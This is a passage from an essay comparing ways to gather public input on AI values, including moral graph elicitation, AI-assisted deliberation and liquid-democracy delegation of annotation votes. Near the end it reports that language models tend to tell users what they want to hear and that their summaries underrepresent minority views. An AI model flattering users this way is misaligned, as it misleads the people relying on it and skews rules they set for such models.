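The team also looked for signs that the method could find expertise without anyone naming the experts. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it concerns a single value that came up in about 13 (22%) of those conversations. People with relevant experience also don't necessarily express the wisest value.

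GPT-4's role is a more serious weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues had it write stories in which the change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

The method has one clear advantage over delegation, because people endorse a view after reading it instead of trusting someone in advance. In the ten-person example, the view behind B would gain an arrow over the view behind A only if most voters had read about both and judged B's wiser. The linguist could not win by collecting votes from people who disagreed. But the method does not count how many people hold each view, so it suits the authority role better than it suits a survey of opinions. It can also produce contradictions, which appear as circles of arrows. The study found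 only one small circle and ignored the arrows in it.

The study did not train a model on its graph, so it could not show whether people would prefer a model trained that way, though the team was already training one on a larger graph. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) later included the method among its "thick models of value", which give values an explicit structure instead of treating them as competing preferences.

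### Deliberation instead of delegation

Some researchers think people should discuss questions of value more instead of delegating them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that AI systems should help citizens deliberate but not reach conclusions for them. The systems could summarise long debates, translate, correct mistaken beliefs about what opponents think, and ask questions that make people examine their own views. In one experiment the paper cites, a chatbot only asked people to set out the arguments for their position, and their positions became less extreme.

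Enríquez and colleagues prefer this to liquid democracy, citing an earlier version of the Columbia experiments as evidence that delegation does worse than both direct voting and abstention. They add that people struggle to assess potential delegates and that delegation concentrates influence. They also argue that liquid democracy addresses who decides but not how those people deliberate.

The Columbia experiments are weaker support than this implies, because the losses from delegation were small and participants never had to find the experts themselves.

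The point about deliberation is more persuasive, at least for questions of value. Someone who delegates a question about fairness may never hear the other side, whereas a discussion might change what they want. On factual questions, however, annotators who talk before voting are more likely to make the same mistakes, which Enríquez and colleagues do not consider in their comparison. Annotators should therefore record their own answers before discussing these questions.

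The paper also acknowledges problems with AI-assisted deliberation. The method's parts have worked in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably in general use. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and their summaries underrepresent minority views. These faults would be especially troublesome if people relied on such summaries to set rules for the same models.

A defender of delegation can reply that most people don't have time to deliberate about everything. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality "often trade off with one another". They hope that AI can ease this conflict. AI can make summaries easier to produce, but people still have to read and think, and Enríquez and colleagues themselves describe deliberation as inherently slow.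 The moral graph process took participants a median of 15 minutes. If three annotators spent that long on each of 10,000 comparisons, they would need 7,500 hours in total. Delegation at least lets people who can't spare the time choose who decides for them, and change their minds later, instead of leaving the decision to whoever has time.

The two approaches can also work together, since deliberation comes before a vote and delegation is a way of casting one. A representative panel could discuss a few general rules, such as when to break a confidence, and vote on them directly. Annotators would then apply the rules to thousands of comparisons and delegate the difficult ones. In Coyne's terms, they would be extending the panel's judgement instead of the developer's. Collective constitutional AI already works in a similar way, in that a representative group chooses the principles and a language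 model applies them. The developer could test whether delegated votes meet the panel's standard by sending a sample of the difficult comparisons back to the panel.
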